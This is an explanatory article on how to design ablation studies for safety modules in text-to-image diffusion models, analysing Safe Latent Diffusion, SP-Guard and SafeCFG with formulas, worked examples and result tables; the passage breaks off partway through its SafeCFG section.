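# Ablation studies of safety modules in generative models: how to find out which inputs, masks, guidance scales, losses and training choices matter

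## What a safety module contains and what an ablation measures

A safety module is a component that developers add to a generative model to reduce harmful output. Some modules change the model's weights during training, while others act during sampling, when the model is generating an image or text. Most combine several pieces, such as extra information about the request, a rule for how strongly to intervene, a map of where to intervene, or additional terms in the training objective. An ablation removes or replaces one of these pieces and measures how the results change.

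Researchers usually compare a complete safety module with an unprotected model or an older method. Krishnamachari (2026) points out in the tutorial *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that this comparison does not show which component produced the gain. If a well-tuned baseline inside the module accounts for 90% of the improvement, the new component contributes little, and only an ablation will reveal this.

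*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced a safety module that later work still uses as a baseline. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts from real users and showed that Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model, produced nudity, violence and other inappropriate content in response, even where the wording looked harmless. The released software included a classifier that withheld offending pictures once they were finished, but operators could turn it off, and at least one public website appeared to have done so. The proposed module acts earlier, while the picture is being generated, so what it can change depends on how the generation process runs.

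### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion and its relatives are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, developers take a picture x₀, mix it with random noise ε, and train a network to predict the noise from the mixture. The mixture at timestep t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first timestep to nearly 0 at the last, when almost nothing but noise remains.

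To make a new picture, the sampler runs this process backwards from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise in the partly denoised image, the sampler removes a small share of it, and the result goes into the next step. Fifty steps is common. Solving the equation above for x₀ with the predicted noise gives a rough guess at the finished picture, which some safety modules use long before sampling ends.

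Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. A decoder then turns the final grid into pixels. A text encoder converts the prompt into a set of vectors called an embedding, and attention layers in the network link each region of the image to the relevant words.

Text-to-image systems commonly strengthen the influence of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, the method of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they drop the condition from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. During sampling they compute both predictions at every step and extrapolate from the unconditional one through the conditional one:

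guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + ω · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅))

Here z is the partly denoised image, c the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt and ω the guidance scale. At ω = 1 the formula gives the conditional prediction. Larger values make the images follow the prompt more closely and vary less. Suppose the unconditional prediction in one cell of the grid is 0.10 and the conditional prediction is 0.14. At ω = 7.5, a usual setting for Stable Diffusion, the guided prediction is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40.

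Some papers define the guidance scale differently. Ho and Salimans write the rule as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one. This is the same rule with ω = 1 + w, so a scale of ω = 7.5 is w = 6.5 in their notation.

### The safety term and the parts of a module

A safety module of the guidance type adds a third prediction, for a text h that describes harmful content, and subtracts the direction that leads towards it:

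safe prediction = guided prediction − s · M ⊙ (ε(z, h) − ε(z, ∅))

Here s is the safety guidance scale, M is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each cell, and ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses this general form with a single factor in place of s and M. In the same example cell, let the harmful-concept prediction be 0.16. The harmful direction is then 0.06, and with s = 5 and M = 1 the module subtracts 0.30, lowering the prediction from 0.40 to 0.10. With M = 0, the prediction stays at 0.40.

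Papers also differ in where they put the safety term, so a safety scale of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing which formula it belongs to. Schramowski and colleagues put the term inside the bracket that ω multiplies, so at ω = 7.5 a safety term of a given size has 7.5 times the effect it would have in the formula above. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) subtracts it from the plain conditional prediction.

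**Conditioning inputs** are the information from which the module computes its intervention. Some modules use only the prompt embedding. Concept Removal Guidance also uses the network's noise predictions at every step to estimate how much of the unwanted concept is present. The estimate is the squared distance between the prompt's prediction and the unconditional one, minus the squared distance between the prompt's prediction and the harmful concept's. It is high when the prompt's prediction is far from the unconditional one and close to the harmful concept's. Choi and colleagues accumulate this quantity over the steps so far and add a look-ahead term computed from the current guess at the finished picture.

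**The scale** can be constant, which Choi and colleagues call negative prompting, or adaptive, meaning the module recomputes it for each prompt, timestep or region. In Concept Removal Guidance, the scale is proportional to the amount by which the estimated presence exceeds a threshold τ, and is zero below that threshold. This rule comes from finding the smallest change to the noise prediction that brings the estimated presence down to τ. Choi and colleagues multiply the result by a constant greater than 1 because that made the removal more robust in practice.

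**The mask** limits the intervention to part of the image. Schramowski and colleagues decide where to intervene element by element, based on the difference between the model's predictions for the prompt and for the harmful concept. Kil and colleagues use the attention layers to find the regions that respond to harmful keywords or example images.

**A gate** determines whether the module intervenes, or from which step. The simplest gate is a warm-up period during which the safety term stays at zero, so that the overall composition can settle before the module alters details. Kil and colleagues compute the cosine between the direction towards the prompt and the direction towards the harmful concept. Once the cosine passes a threshold, guidance stays on for the remaining steps.

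**Auxiliary losses** are terms that developers add to the main safety objective, often to protect ordinary behaviour. They exist only in modules that involve training. *SafeCFG* (Pan, Zha and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network that replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, using a loss with two terms. For harmful prompts, one term drives the replacement towards a value that reverses the direction of guidance. For harmless prompts, the other protects ordinary behaviour by keeping the replacement's prediction close to the original unconditional one.

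These components can overlap in real systems. The threshold τ in Concept Removal Guidance is a gate, since the module does nothing below it, but τ also enters the formula for the scale. Lowering it changes both when the module acts and how strongly. To measure the effect of the gate alone, an experimenter has to hold the scale fixed by some other means.

Language models have counterparts to most of these parts. A safety classifier is a separate model that takes the prompt, the draft answer or both and outputs a probability of harm. Its inputs correspond to the conditioning inputs, and the threshold above which the system blocks an answer is a gate. Safety training changes the language model's own weights, typically by fine-tuning on refusals or on people's preferences between answers, and the experimenter can ablate the losses and the weight given to each. Activation steering is the closest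 counterpart to guidance. An operator adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations as it generates text. The multiplier on that direction works like a guidance scale, and the choice of which tokens (word fragments) to steer works like a mask.

### The measures and their error

The **unsafe rate** is the share of outputs that a detector or judge marks as harmful, so a reported rate is incomplete without its detector and threshold. Choi and colleagues count a picture as unsafe when NudeNet, a nudity classifier, gives it a score above 0.6. They call this rate the attack success rate when attackers designed the prompts to defeat safeguards. Kil and colleagues use a vision-language model as the judge and sort pictures into four classes, including one for pictures that no longer show anything relevant to the prompt.

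Utility, meaning how well the model still does harmless tasks, needs measures of its own. The **Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)**, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced, compares two sets of images. A pretrained image network turns each picture into a vector of features, and the measure compares the means m and covariances C of the two sets:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

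A lower FID means the generated images are closer to the reference set. In work on safety modules, the reference set is often the unprotected model's output on harmless prompts, so FID measures how much the module changes ordinary images. FID values from different papers are not comparable. For example, SAFREE, an older safety method, has an FID of 55.79 in the results of Choi and colleagues and 8.96 in those of Kil and colleagues, though both measure it against Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts from the same collection of captions.

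**CLIPScore** measures how well an image matches its text. CLIP is a model that places images and texts in one vector space. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) defines the score as 2.5 times the cosine between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. Papers on safety modules often seem to report the cosine alone, sometimes multiplied by 100. Unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores 31.10 in one of the two papers just mentioned and 0.268 in the other.

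**LPIPS** (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the distance between two individual images using the internal features of a pretrained network. When the two images are generated from the same prompt and starting noise, one with the module and one without, LPIPS measures how much the module changed the image. A low value is good on harmless prompts, but the module is meant to cause some change on harmful ones. All of these measures can miss real damage.

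A rate from a finite test also carries sampling error. If a share p of n independent outputs is unsafe, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Kil and colleagues test each category of harm on 60 prompts. If 12 of 60 pictures are unsafe, the unsafe rate p is 0.20 and its standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80/60), or about 5.2 percentage points. A rough 95% interval is p plus or minus two standard errors, or 10% to 30%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be 1.3 points. The formula assumes independent outputs, and ten pictures from one prompt are not independent. Krishnamachari calls the mistake of treating them as independent "pseudoreplication", and recommends reducing each independent unit to one summary number before calculating any error. Variation between training seeds adds further uncertainty.

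### What an ablation asks

An ablation measures how much one part contributes in a particular system, on a particular test, with particular settings. The result can change considerably when these change. Choi and colleagues tested negative prompting, which uses a constant scale, and their own adaptive rule on several image models. The unsafe rates below are for P4D, a set of adversarial prompts for nudity, and the FID values are for harmless prompts.

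| Model and sampler | Unsafe rate, constant scale | Unsafe rate, adaptive rule | FID, constant scale | FID, adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, DDPM sampler | 33.8% | 2.6% | 51.74 | 36.05 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, DPM-Solver++ sampler | 29.8% | 2.0% | 45.54 | 17.57 |
| SDXL | 20.5% | 6.0% | 44.81 | 44.77 |
| Stable Diffusion v3 | 13.9% | 6.0% | 35.83 | 35.46 |

The adaptive rule reduces the unsafe rate in every case. Its benefit to harmless pictures is large on the oldest model, grows when only the sampler changes, and nearly disappears on the two newer models. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that adaptive scaling always protects image quality. Krishnamachari adds that a clean ablation also does not show that the parts are independent, or that no further part could be removed without harm.

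A **leave-one-out** ablation removes one part from the full system, while an **add-one-in** ablation adds one part to the baseline. Krishnamachari describes a cumulative version that adds the parts one after another, so the credit each part receives can depend on the order. The tutorial also describes the **component swap**, which replaces a part with a simpler alternative, as in the table above.

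Leave-one-out and add-one-in can disagree sharply about the same part. Take a module with two parts, A and B, each on or off, and write y(none), y(A), y(B) and y(AB) for the unsafe rates of the four versions. Add-one-in measures y(A) − y(none). Leave-one-out measures y(AB) − y(B). The **main effect** of A is the average of the two:

main effect of A = ½ · ((y(A) − y(none)) + (y(AB) − y(B)))

and the **interaction** is the amount by which the effect of A changes when B is present:

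interaction = (y(AB) − y(B)) − (y(A) − y(none))

Some textbooks also halve the interaction, so readers may need to check which definition a source uses. Two invented modules show why this matters. Their figures are unsafe rates in percent, so a negative effect is an improvement.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Add-one-in, A | Leave-one-out, A | Main effect, A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
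| Parts that help each other | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 | −20 | −30 | −25 | −10 |
| Parts that overlap | 60 | 20 | 20 | 18 | −40 | −2 | −21 | +38 |

In the overlapping module, removing either part alone raises the unsafe rate by two points. A reader might therefore delete both, which would raise the rate from 18% to 60%. In the other module, the leave-one-out effects are 30 and 20 points, which add up to more than the whole module's 40-point effect. A leave-one-out table alone cannot reveal either problem, because it does not include all four cells.

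A **factorial design** runs combinations of parts switched on and off, so the experimenter can estimate interactions between them. Testing every combination of five parts takes 32 runs, while leave-one-out takes six, including the full system. Fractional designs run a structured subset of the combinations, but they can't estimate all the interactions.

A **sweep** varies one setting over a range and holds everything else at its default. For example, *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) raised a video model's guidance scale from the default 4.5 to 6.4, 9.0 and 12.7. It started all runs of a prompt from the same noise, so that every clip had a counterpart at the default scale. On prompts that forbid some content, the scale of 6.4 repaired eight clips and broke eight others. The average stayed the same, and the sixteen changes were visible only because the clips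 were paired. The higher scales also gave no net gain beyond chance variation.

A sweep of one setting cannot detect interactions with other settings. If a stronger scale helps only when the mask is accurate, sweeping the scale with a poor default mask will show no improvement, and neither will sweeping the mask with a weak default scale.

### Why adaptive parts need a matched control

Removing an adaptive part usually also changes the total amount of intervention. Suppose a module sets its guidance scale to 8 on prompts it scores as harmful and to 0 on the rest, and the test set has equal numbers of each. The average scale is 4. Replacing the adaptive rule with a fixed scale of 8 doubles the total, and the harmless pictures may well get worse for that reason alone. Similarly, removing a mask that covers a fifth of the image lets the guidance act on five times the area.

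When Kil and colleagues removed the gate from their module, guidance ran at every step and image-text match fell. They attribute the drop to over-intervention, which is plausible. But removing the gate changed both when the module intervened and for how long, so the comparison does not show whether the gate picked good moments or merely kept the intervention short.

A **matched control** replaces a component with a simpler one while keeping something else equal, such as the total amount of intervention. For the imaginary module, it would be a constant scale of 4. If that control did as well on safety and on harmless pictures, the adaptive rule would have contributed only its average strength. If it did worse, the difference would come from how the rule distributes the intervention.

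The cleanest published case concerns ordinary guidance rather than safety. Wang, Dufour and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers*, asked whether the guidance scale should vary over the denoising steps. They tried six schedules on a small image dataset, normalising each so that its total over all steps matched the constant scale's. A linear schedule, for instance, rises from zero to twice the constant. Rising schedules performed clearly better than the constant scale, falling ones performed clearly worse, and the two that changed direction midway performed about the same. Because the totals were equal, the differences must come from timing.

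Wang and colleagues also set guidance to zero in one 50-timestep window at a time and kept it constant elsewhere. FID improved when they removed guidance early and got much worse when they removed it late. Zeroing any window lowers the total guidance, so these runs are not matched with uninterrupted guidance, but they are matched with one another because each loses the same nominal amount.

A matched control can also show that an adaptive part gains little from adapting. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (Chadha, 2026) studies a small reasoning model in which a learned controller chooses when to revise an internal goal. Chadha set the controller's threshold on separate data, using only the number of interventions, so that it intervened about twice per problem. She then compared it with fixed timings that also intervened twice. On three training seeds, the controller scored 2.05, 0.34 and 0.06 percentage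 points below the best fixed timing. The smallest gap is weak evidence, because picking the best of several fixed timings on the test data slightly favours the fixed side. Still, on one seed the controller varied its timing widely between problems and gained nothing by it, so a part can respond to its inputs without those responses being useful.

The experimenter also has to decide what to hold equal, and the configured value is often the wrong choice. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) compared two ways of steering a language model on randomly chosen tokens. At the same nominal probability, the two methods steered quite different shares of the text. With those shares matched, neither method was better throughout. One still reduced toxicity more over much of the range, and the other was competitive on a second task. Diffusion guidance has the same problem. The length of the harmful direction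 varies with the prompt and the timestep, so equal guidance scales can produce corrections of different sizes.

One remedy is to match the size of the change. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes selected internal features from a language model and, as a control, removes random other features with the same total magnitude, within a tolerance. This separates the effect of which features were removed from the effect of how much was removed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three controls for a learned steering direction: a direction of the same length, one derived from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and one that disturbs the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The learned direction shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while the shifts from all three controls were near zero. The third control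 is the most demanding because it rules out the possibility that any equally disruptive change would have had the same effect.

When there is no obvious quantity to match, the experimenter can require the adaptive part to beat every constant in a sweep. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) did this for a method that improves how well pictures fit their prompts. With equal computation, the adaptive strength averaged 56.1 over three benchmarks, and five constant strengths averaged between 54.0 and 54.5. The best constant tied with the adaptive strength on two of the benchmarks, so the adaptive strength's advantage over a well-chosen constant came from the third.

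Choi and colleagues apply the same idea to safety, varying the settings of each method and plotting image-text match against attack success. Across the range they explored, their adaptive rule kept a better match than constant guidance at the same level of safety, so its advantage doesn't come from comparing a well-chosen strength with a badly chosen one. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gate from that of the adaptive scale, because constant guidance has neither. Separating them would take a version that switches on at the same threshold but then applies a fixed scale.

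## Strength and mask changed together: Safe Latent Diffusion and SP-Guard

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) has five numerical settings, and its developers published four presets of increasing strength. Later papers mostly compare their own methods with these presets. Each step from one preset to the next changes at least three settings at once, so comparing presets can't show which setting matters. SP-Guard, a 2025 successor, replaced both the strength rule and the mask, and its published results similarly don't separate the effects of the two changes.

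### How Safe Latent Diffusion sets its strength

Schramowski and colleagues describe harmful content with one text of 20 words and phrases, ranging from "hate" and "violence" to "drug use" and "theft". The module combines the predictions for the empty prompt, the user's prompt c and the harmful text h as follows:

safe prediction = ε(z, ∅) + ω · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − γ)

γ = μ ⊙ (ε(z, h) − ε(z, ∅)) + m · ν

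The factor μ has a value for each cell and serves as both scale and mask. It depends on the difference D = ε(z, c) − ε(z, h):

μ = min(1, s · |D|) where D < λ, and 0 elsewhere

Here s is the safety scale and λ is a threshold. The last term is momentum, a running average ν of past corrections, weighted by m. At each step the module updates ν to β · ν + (1 − β) · γ. During a warm-up period, the module computes γ and ν but does not yet subtract γ.

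Schramowski and colleagues print the formula for μ with "max" where "min" belongs, although they explain in the text that they clip the factor to avoid artifacts. The code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the released software, caps the factor at 1. A module rebuilt from the printed formula would be far stronger. For example, with s = 1,000 and D = −0.02, the factor would be 20 instead of 1.

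The table lists the presets and the results that Schramowski and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion v1.4. They generated ten pictures for each of their 4,703 prompts (a set called I2P) and counted a picture as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it. The FID values are for pictures generated from captions of everyday photographs.

| Preset | Warm-up steps | Scale s | Threshold λ | Momentum weight m | Momentum decay β | Unsafe rate | FID |
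|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | – | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% | 18.76 |

The drops in the unsafe rate are much larger than sampling error, since with 4,703 prompts the standard error of each rate is at most 0.7 points. On Stable Diffusion v2.0, the same presets lowered the rate from 40% to 10%. Schramowski and colleagues also estimate that their classifiers' false positive rate is about equal to the unsafe rate measured under Max, so a stronger setting could hardly lower the measured rate further.

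### Which setting does the work

The formula rules out some explanations for the differences between presets. In the example cell from the previous section, the predictions are 0.10 for the empty prompt, 0.14 for the user's prompt and 0.16 for the harmful text. D is −0.02, which is below every threshold in the table, and s · |D| is at least 4, so all four presets set μ to 1. Leaving momentum and warm-up aside, they all lower the guided prediction from 0.40 to 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.06) = −0.05. If the user's prompt gives 0.18 instead, D becomes +0.02, and the presets differ only because of their thresholds. Weak and Medium leave the cell at 0.70, while Strong and Max lower it to 0.25.

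The scale s has no further effect once |D| exceeds 1/s, which is 0.005 for Weak and 0.0002 for Max. Max's larger scale therefore changes μ relative to Strong only in cells where |D| is below 0.0005. Such cells are probably rare, given that Schramowski and colleagues recommend thresholds of up to 0.03. Strong and Max also use the same momentum settings. The drop from 13% to 9% therefore probably comes from Max's threshold of 1.0, which practically switches the mask off, or from its lack of warm-up. Running Strong once with Max's threshold and once without warm-up would separate these two causes.

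The cap of 1 on μ does not limit the whole correction, because momentum adds to it. If a cell receives the same push g at every step, γ settles at g/(1 − m), which is 1.43g under Medium and 2g under Strong. Momentum also builds up during the warm-up, so the first correction can be large even when it comes late. For a constant push, the first correction is 1.68g under Strong and g under Max.

Schramowski and colleagues have an appendix called "SLD Ablation Studies", but it consists of example pictures. One grid varies the warm-up and the threshold together, as in a factorial design, but gives no unsafe rates. It uses a scale of 100 and no momentum, which matches none of the presets. A second grid varies momentum and shows that weights above 0.5 can cause visible artifacts. This fits the formula, since a weight of 0.8 would multiply a constant push by five.

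A proper ablation would need no training, because the released software takes the five settings as separate arguments. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, lists the Medium values as the defaults. Hugging Face no longer maintains the software, but it still runs.

### The diagnosis behind SP-Guard

Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, examined why the presets fail on some prompts. In their examples, Medium was enough for one prompt, while another still produced harmful pictures under Max. They blame the cap on μ, which leaves too little strength for very harmful prompts. They also found that μ spreads over more of the picture as the presets get stronger, so Max can turn one harmful picture into another. Finally, they object that μ grows with |D|, which makes the correction strongest where the prompt and the harmful text differ most.

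The formula supports the complaint about spreading, for weaker settings as well as Max. Suppose the user's prompt gives 0.04 in the example cell, which moves the cell away from the harmful concept. D is then −0.12, and even Weak sets μ to 1. The prediction falls from −0.35 to −0.80, although the cell needed no correction. The correction also depends on the sign of D. Reversing every direction in the original example cell changes D to +0.02, and Weak and Medium then do nothing.

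The objection about |D| is correct but probably matters less. When the prompt's prediction exactly equals the harmful one, D is zero and no preset intervenes, although this is clearly where intervention is most needed. But because of the cap, μ falls below 1 only where the two predictions differ by less than 0.005 under Weak and 0.0002 under Max.

Other researchers explain the same failures differently. Kil and colleagues blame the single broad harmful text, which they consider too coarse for precise removal. *SafeGuide*, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the timing and strength of guidance for each prompt, attributes the failures to fixed schedules. Each group built a method to fix the fault it identified. These explanations could all be partly right, and a better overall score for one method does not confirm the explanation behind it.

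### Yu and Moon's replacement

SP-Guard first estimates how risky the prompt is. Write d(c) = ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) for the direction towards the prompt, and d(h) for the direction towards a harmful text h. For each harmful text on a list, the module averages the cosine between the two directions over the first ten steps, and it keeps the highest average:

P = max over h of [ average over the first 10 steps of cos(d(c), d(h)) ]

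From then on the factor μ is the product of a schedule, the risk score and a mask:

μ = k(t) · max(0, P) · M

M = 1 + |ψ| where |d(h)| is in its top 10%, and 0 elsewhere

Here ψ is the cosine between the two directions at one position in the picture. Yu and Moon set the schedule k(t) to 4 in the steps after the score is ready and lower it to 1 later to avoid artifacts while the model fills in details. The score stays fixed, whereas the adaptive rule of Choi and colleagues updates its estimate at every step.

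SP-Guard can therefore make much stronger corrections than Safe Latent Diffusion. In the early phase, μ is at least 4P inside the mask, so it exceeds 1 whenever P is above 0.25. With P = 0.5 and perfectly aligned directions, μ is 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the original example cell goes from 0.40 to −1.40. In the late phase, μ is 1 and the cell ends at −0.05, as it did under Safe Latent Diffusion.

The mask always covers 10% of the values, chosen only by the size of the harmful direction. A harmless prompt therefore gets a mask too, and only a low score can keep the correction small. As printed, the absolute value in M gives a position where the prompt points directly away from the harmful concept the same bonus as one where it points towards it. This may be a misprint, but it affects anyone who tries to reproduce the mask.

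Compared with SLD-max, SP-Guard has a risk score, no cap on μ, a different mask, a ten-step delay, a falling schedule and no momentum. A difference in results could come from any one of these changes or from several together.

### SP-Guard against the presets

Yu and Moon tested on I2P and on three sets of prompts designed to get past safeguards. Their unsafe rate is the average over four classifiers. Each table entry gives the unsafe rate in percent, followed by the LPIPS distance from the unprotected model's picture, except in the last row, which gives FID on harmless captions. SEGA is an earlier method for steering pictures with text.

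| Test | No module | SEGA | SLD-medium | SLD-strong | SLD-max | SP-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 25.16 | 13.94 / 0.32 | 15.27 / 0.34 | 11.56 / 0.45 | 9.97 / 0.56 | 11.23 / 0.39 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 78.51 | 61.30 / 0.40 | 68.00 / 0.36 | 52.73 / 0.47 | 33.83 / 0.56 | 25.45 / 0.51 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.25 | 58.10 / 0.29 | 60.47 / 0.30 | 52.18 / 0.43 | 41.92 / 0.54 | 48.58 / 0.38 |
| UnlearnDiff | 27.20 | 18.15 / 0.33 | 18.82 / 0.34 | 15.51 / 0.44 | 13.36 / 0.54 | 15.09 / 0.40 |
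| FID | 19.36 | 23.40 | 22.51 | 25.83 | 33.85 | 20.78 |

Yu and Moon write in their abstract that SP-Guard "generates safer images than existing methods". Compared with SLD-max, this is true only on Ring-A-Bell. SLD-max has a lower unsafe rate on the other three sets, by 1.3 points on I2P, 6.7 on MMA-Diffusion and 1.7 on UnlearnDiff. The average unsafe rates over the four sets are nearly equal, at 25.1% for SP-Guard and 24.8% for SLD-max. In the body of the paper, Yu and Moon describe the two methods as comparably safe, which is a fair summary.

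SP-Guard's main advantage is that it alters the images little. Its FID is 20.78, close to the unprotected model's 19.36, while SLD-max reaches 33.85. The SLD-max figure deserves some caution, because Schramowski and colleagues found that the same preset raised FID by only 4.3 points on the same base model, compared with 14.5 in Yu and Moon's results. The two groups may have used different samplers or reference images. The size of SP-Guard's lead over SLD-max depends on which result is used.

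The LPIPS figures are harder to interpret because they come from prompts meant to produce harmful pictures, on which a module that did nothing would get a perfect score.

### Comparing along a trade-off curve

Turning up the strength of most safety modules makes them safer but degrades the pictures somewhat. A comparison that tests each method at only one setting therefore reflects both the quality of the methods and the choice of settings. For example, Schramowski and colleagues write that their module mitigates harm better than a negative prompt, which puts the harmful text in place of the empty prompt. The negative prompt had an unsafe rate of 18%, which is higher than the module's rate at the Strong and Max presets but slightly lower than its rate at Medium, so the ranking depends on the preset.

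A fairer approach, which Choi and colleagues also took, is to run each method at several strengths and plot safety against preservation. One method is better than another where its curve shows more safety at the same preservation. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) mainly compare methods this way in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method adjusts the prompt embedding during sampling, using a detector's score for the predicted finished picture. On nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, one setting produced 79% safe pictures with a preservation (1 minus LPIPS) of 0.90, and another produced 88% with a preservation of 0.84. Neither setting is better on both measures, but both beat Safe Latent Diffusion, which produced 76% safe pictures with a preservation of 0.65.

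Na and colleagues repeated the runs behind their curves with three sampling seeds and plotted the spread, so a reader can see whether two curves differ by more than the variation between seeds. Their curve for Safe Latent Diffusion connects only three settings, Medium, Strong and Max. Warm-up, scale and threshold all change between these settings, which were not chosen to give the best safety at each level of preservation. For their own method, they picked five settings on the nudity prompts and six on the violence prompts. A better-tuned Safe Latent Diffusion might lie above the curve they drew.

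Drawing the same kind of line between the SLD presets makes Yu and Moon's table more informative. On I2P, SP-Guard's unsafe rate of 11.23% falls between those of SLD-strong and SLD-max. Interpolating between the two presets gives an LPIPS of about 0.47 at that rate, compared with SP-Guard's 0.39. On MMA-Diffusion the figures are 0.47 and 0.38, and on UnlearnDiff they are 0.46 and 0.40. Ring-A-Bell needs no interpolation because SP-Guard beats SLD-max on both measures. So at equal safety, SP-Guard changes the pictures less than the presets do on all four sets. This supports SP-Guard as a whole more strongly than the comparison with SLD-max alone, at least against the presets as published.

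Yu and Moon's only ablation also uses such a plot. They varied the maximum of the schedule from 2.0 to 6.0 in steps of 0.5, and they tried a cosine-shaped schedule instead of the step. The points stayed on the Pareto front, meaning that no competing method in the plot was both safer and closer to the original pictures, so SP-Guard does not depend on one particular maximum. But the risk score and the mask were active in every run. Yu and Moon credit the mask with the low LPIPS values and the score with consistent safety across prompts, but their evidence for both claims is a comparison with methods that differ from SP-Guard in many ways.

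SEGA is the closest method in the table to SP-Guard without the risk score. Like SP-Guard, it limits its corrections to the largest values of the harmful direction, but the user fixes their strength in advance. On three of the four prompt sets, SEGA is both safer and closer to the original images than SLD-medium, so a mask of this type may well help by itself. On every set, SP-Guard is safer than SEGA but also changes the images more. The table has only one setting for SEGA, so it can't show whether the risk score improved the trade-off between safety and preserving the image or SP-Guard only made stronger corrections with the same trade-off.

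### The runs that would separate score from mask

Comparing four versions of SP-Guard would answer the question. All four should use the same ten-step delay, schedule and harmful texts, and each prompt should start from the same noise in every version.

| Version | Risk score | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Full SP-Guard | P, computed for each prompt | top 10% |
| Constant score with mask | one constant for all prompts | top 10% |
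| Score without mask | P, computed for each prompt | 1 everywhere |
| Neither | one constant for all prompts | 1 everywhere |

Each version needs its own curve, because removing the mask lets the correction act on ten times as many values, and a badly chosen constant would make the version without the score look worse than it is. The simplest way to draw the curves is to multiply μ by a number a and run each version at about five values of a. The choice of constant then doesn't matter, because a rescales it. Varying the schedule's maximum, as Yu and Moon did, is less suitable because it strengthens the early phase but leaves the late phase at 1, which changes the correction's timing as well as its strength.

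The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of versions. If the test contains only harmful prompts, their scores may all be similar, and replacing them with a constant could work just as well. The score is most useful on harmless prompts, where it can weaken the correction. The curves should therefore plot the unsafe rate on harmful prompts against LPIPS on harmless ones, where any change is unwanted.

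An experimenter can then pick one level of LPIPS, read the unsafe rate from each of the four curves, and compute the main effects and the interaction as in the previous section. If the constant score with the mask matches the full version, the risk score contributes only an average strength. If the risk score without the mask matches the full version, SP-Guard's low FID comes from weaker corrections on harmless prompts, and choosing positions with the mask adds nothing measurable. The interaction would also show whether the effects of the mask and the score overlap, which is plausible because both limit the damage to harmless pictures.

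Another useful ablation would replace the graded score with one that is either on or off, depending on whether P passes a threshold. If this version did as well, the method would only need to detect harmful prompts, not estimate how harmful they are.

Testing four versions at five strengths on the 4,703 I2P prompts and 1,000 harmless captions would produce about 114,000 pictures. Na and colleagues measured 22.7 seconds for a batch of four pictures with Safe Latent Diffusion. At that speed, the experiment would take about seven and a half days on one graphics processor, which is modest. SP-Guard would add some time because it compares the prompt with several harmful texts in the first ten steps.

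## Guidance scale in training and in sampling: SafeCFG and erasure in few-step models

The four versions of SP-Guard proposed above need no training, because its risk score and mask act only during sampling. Other safety modules have a trained part, so a guidance scale can be set during training, sampling, or both. Changing the training scale requires retraining because it affects the weights, whereas an operator can change the sampling scale for each picture. Papers often call both "the guidance scale", so readers can easily mistake a test of one for a test of the other.

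### How SafeCFG reverses guidance

Pan and colleagues leave the diffusion model's weights unchanged and train a two-layer transformer, the redirector. It takes the prompt embedding c and outputs a rewritten embedding R(c). In the guidance formula, R(c) replaces the empty prompt:

safe prediction = ε(z, c) + w · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, R(c)))

The scale w follows Ho and Salimans's convention, so w = 0 means no guidance. The training loss is a squared error whose target depends on the label of the prompt:

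harmless prompts: ‖ε(z, R(c)) − ε(z, ∅)‖²

harmful prompts: ‖ε(z, R(c)) − (2ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅))‖²

A redirector that matches the harmless target leaves ordinary guidance unchanged. The harmful term trains the redirector toward a prediction twice as far from the unconditional prediction as the prompt's own prediction is, which makes guidance point away from the prompt. In the earlier example cell, the prediction is 0.10 for the empty prompt and 0.14 for the user's prompt, so the harmful target is 0.18. At w = 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.14 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.44, while a redirector that matches the harmful target gives 0.14 − 7.5 × 0.04 = −0.16.

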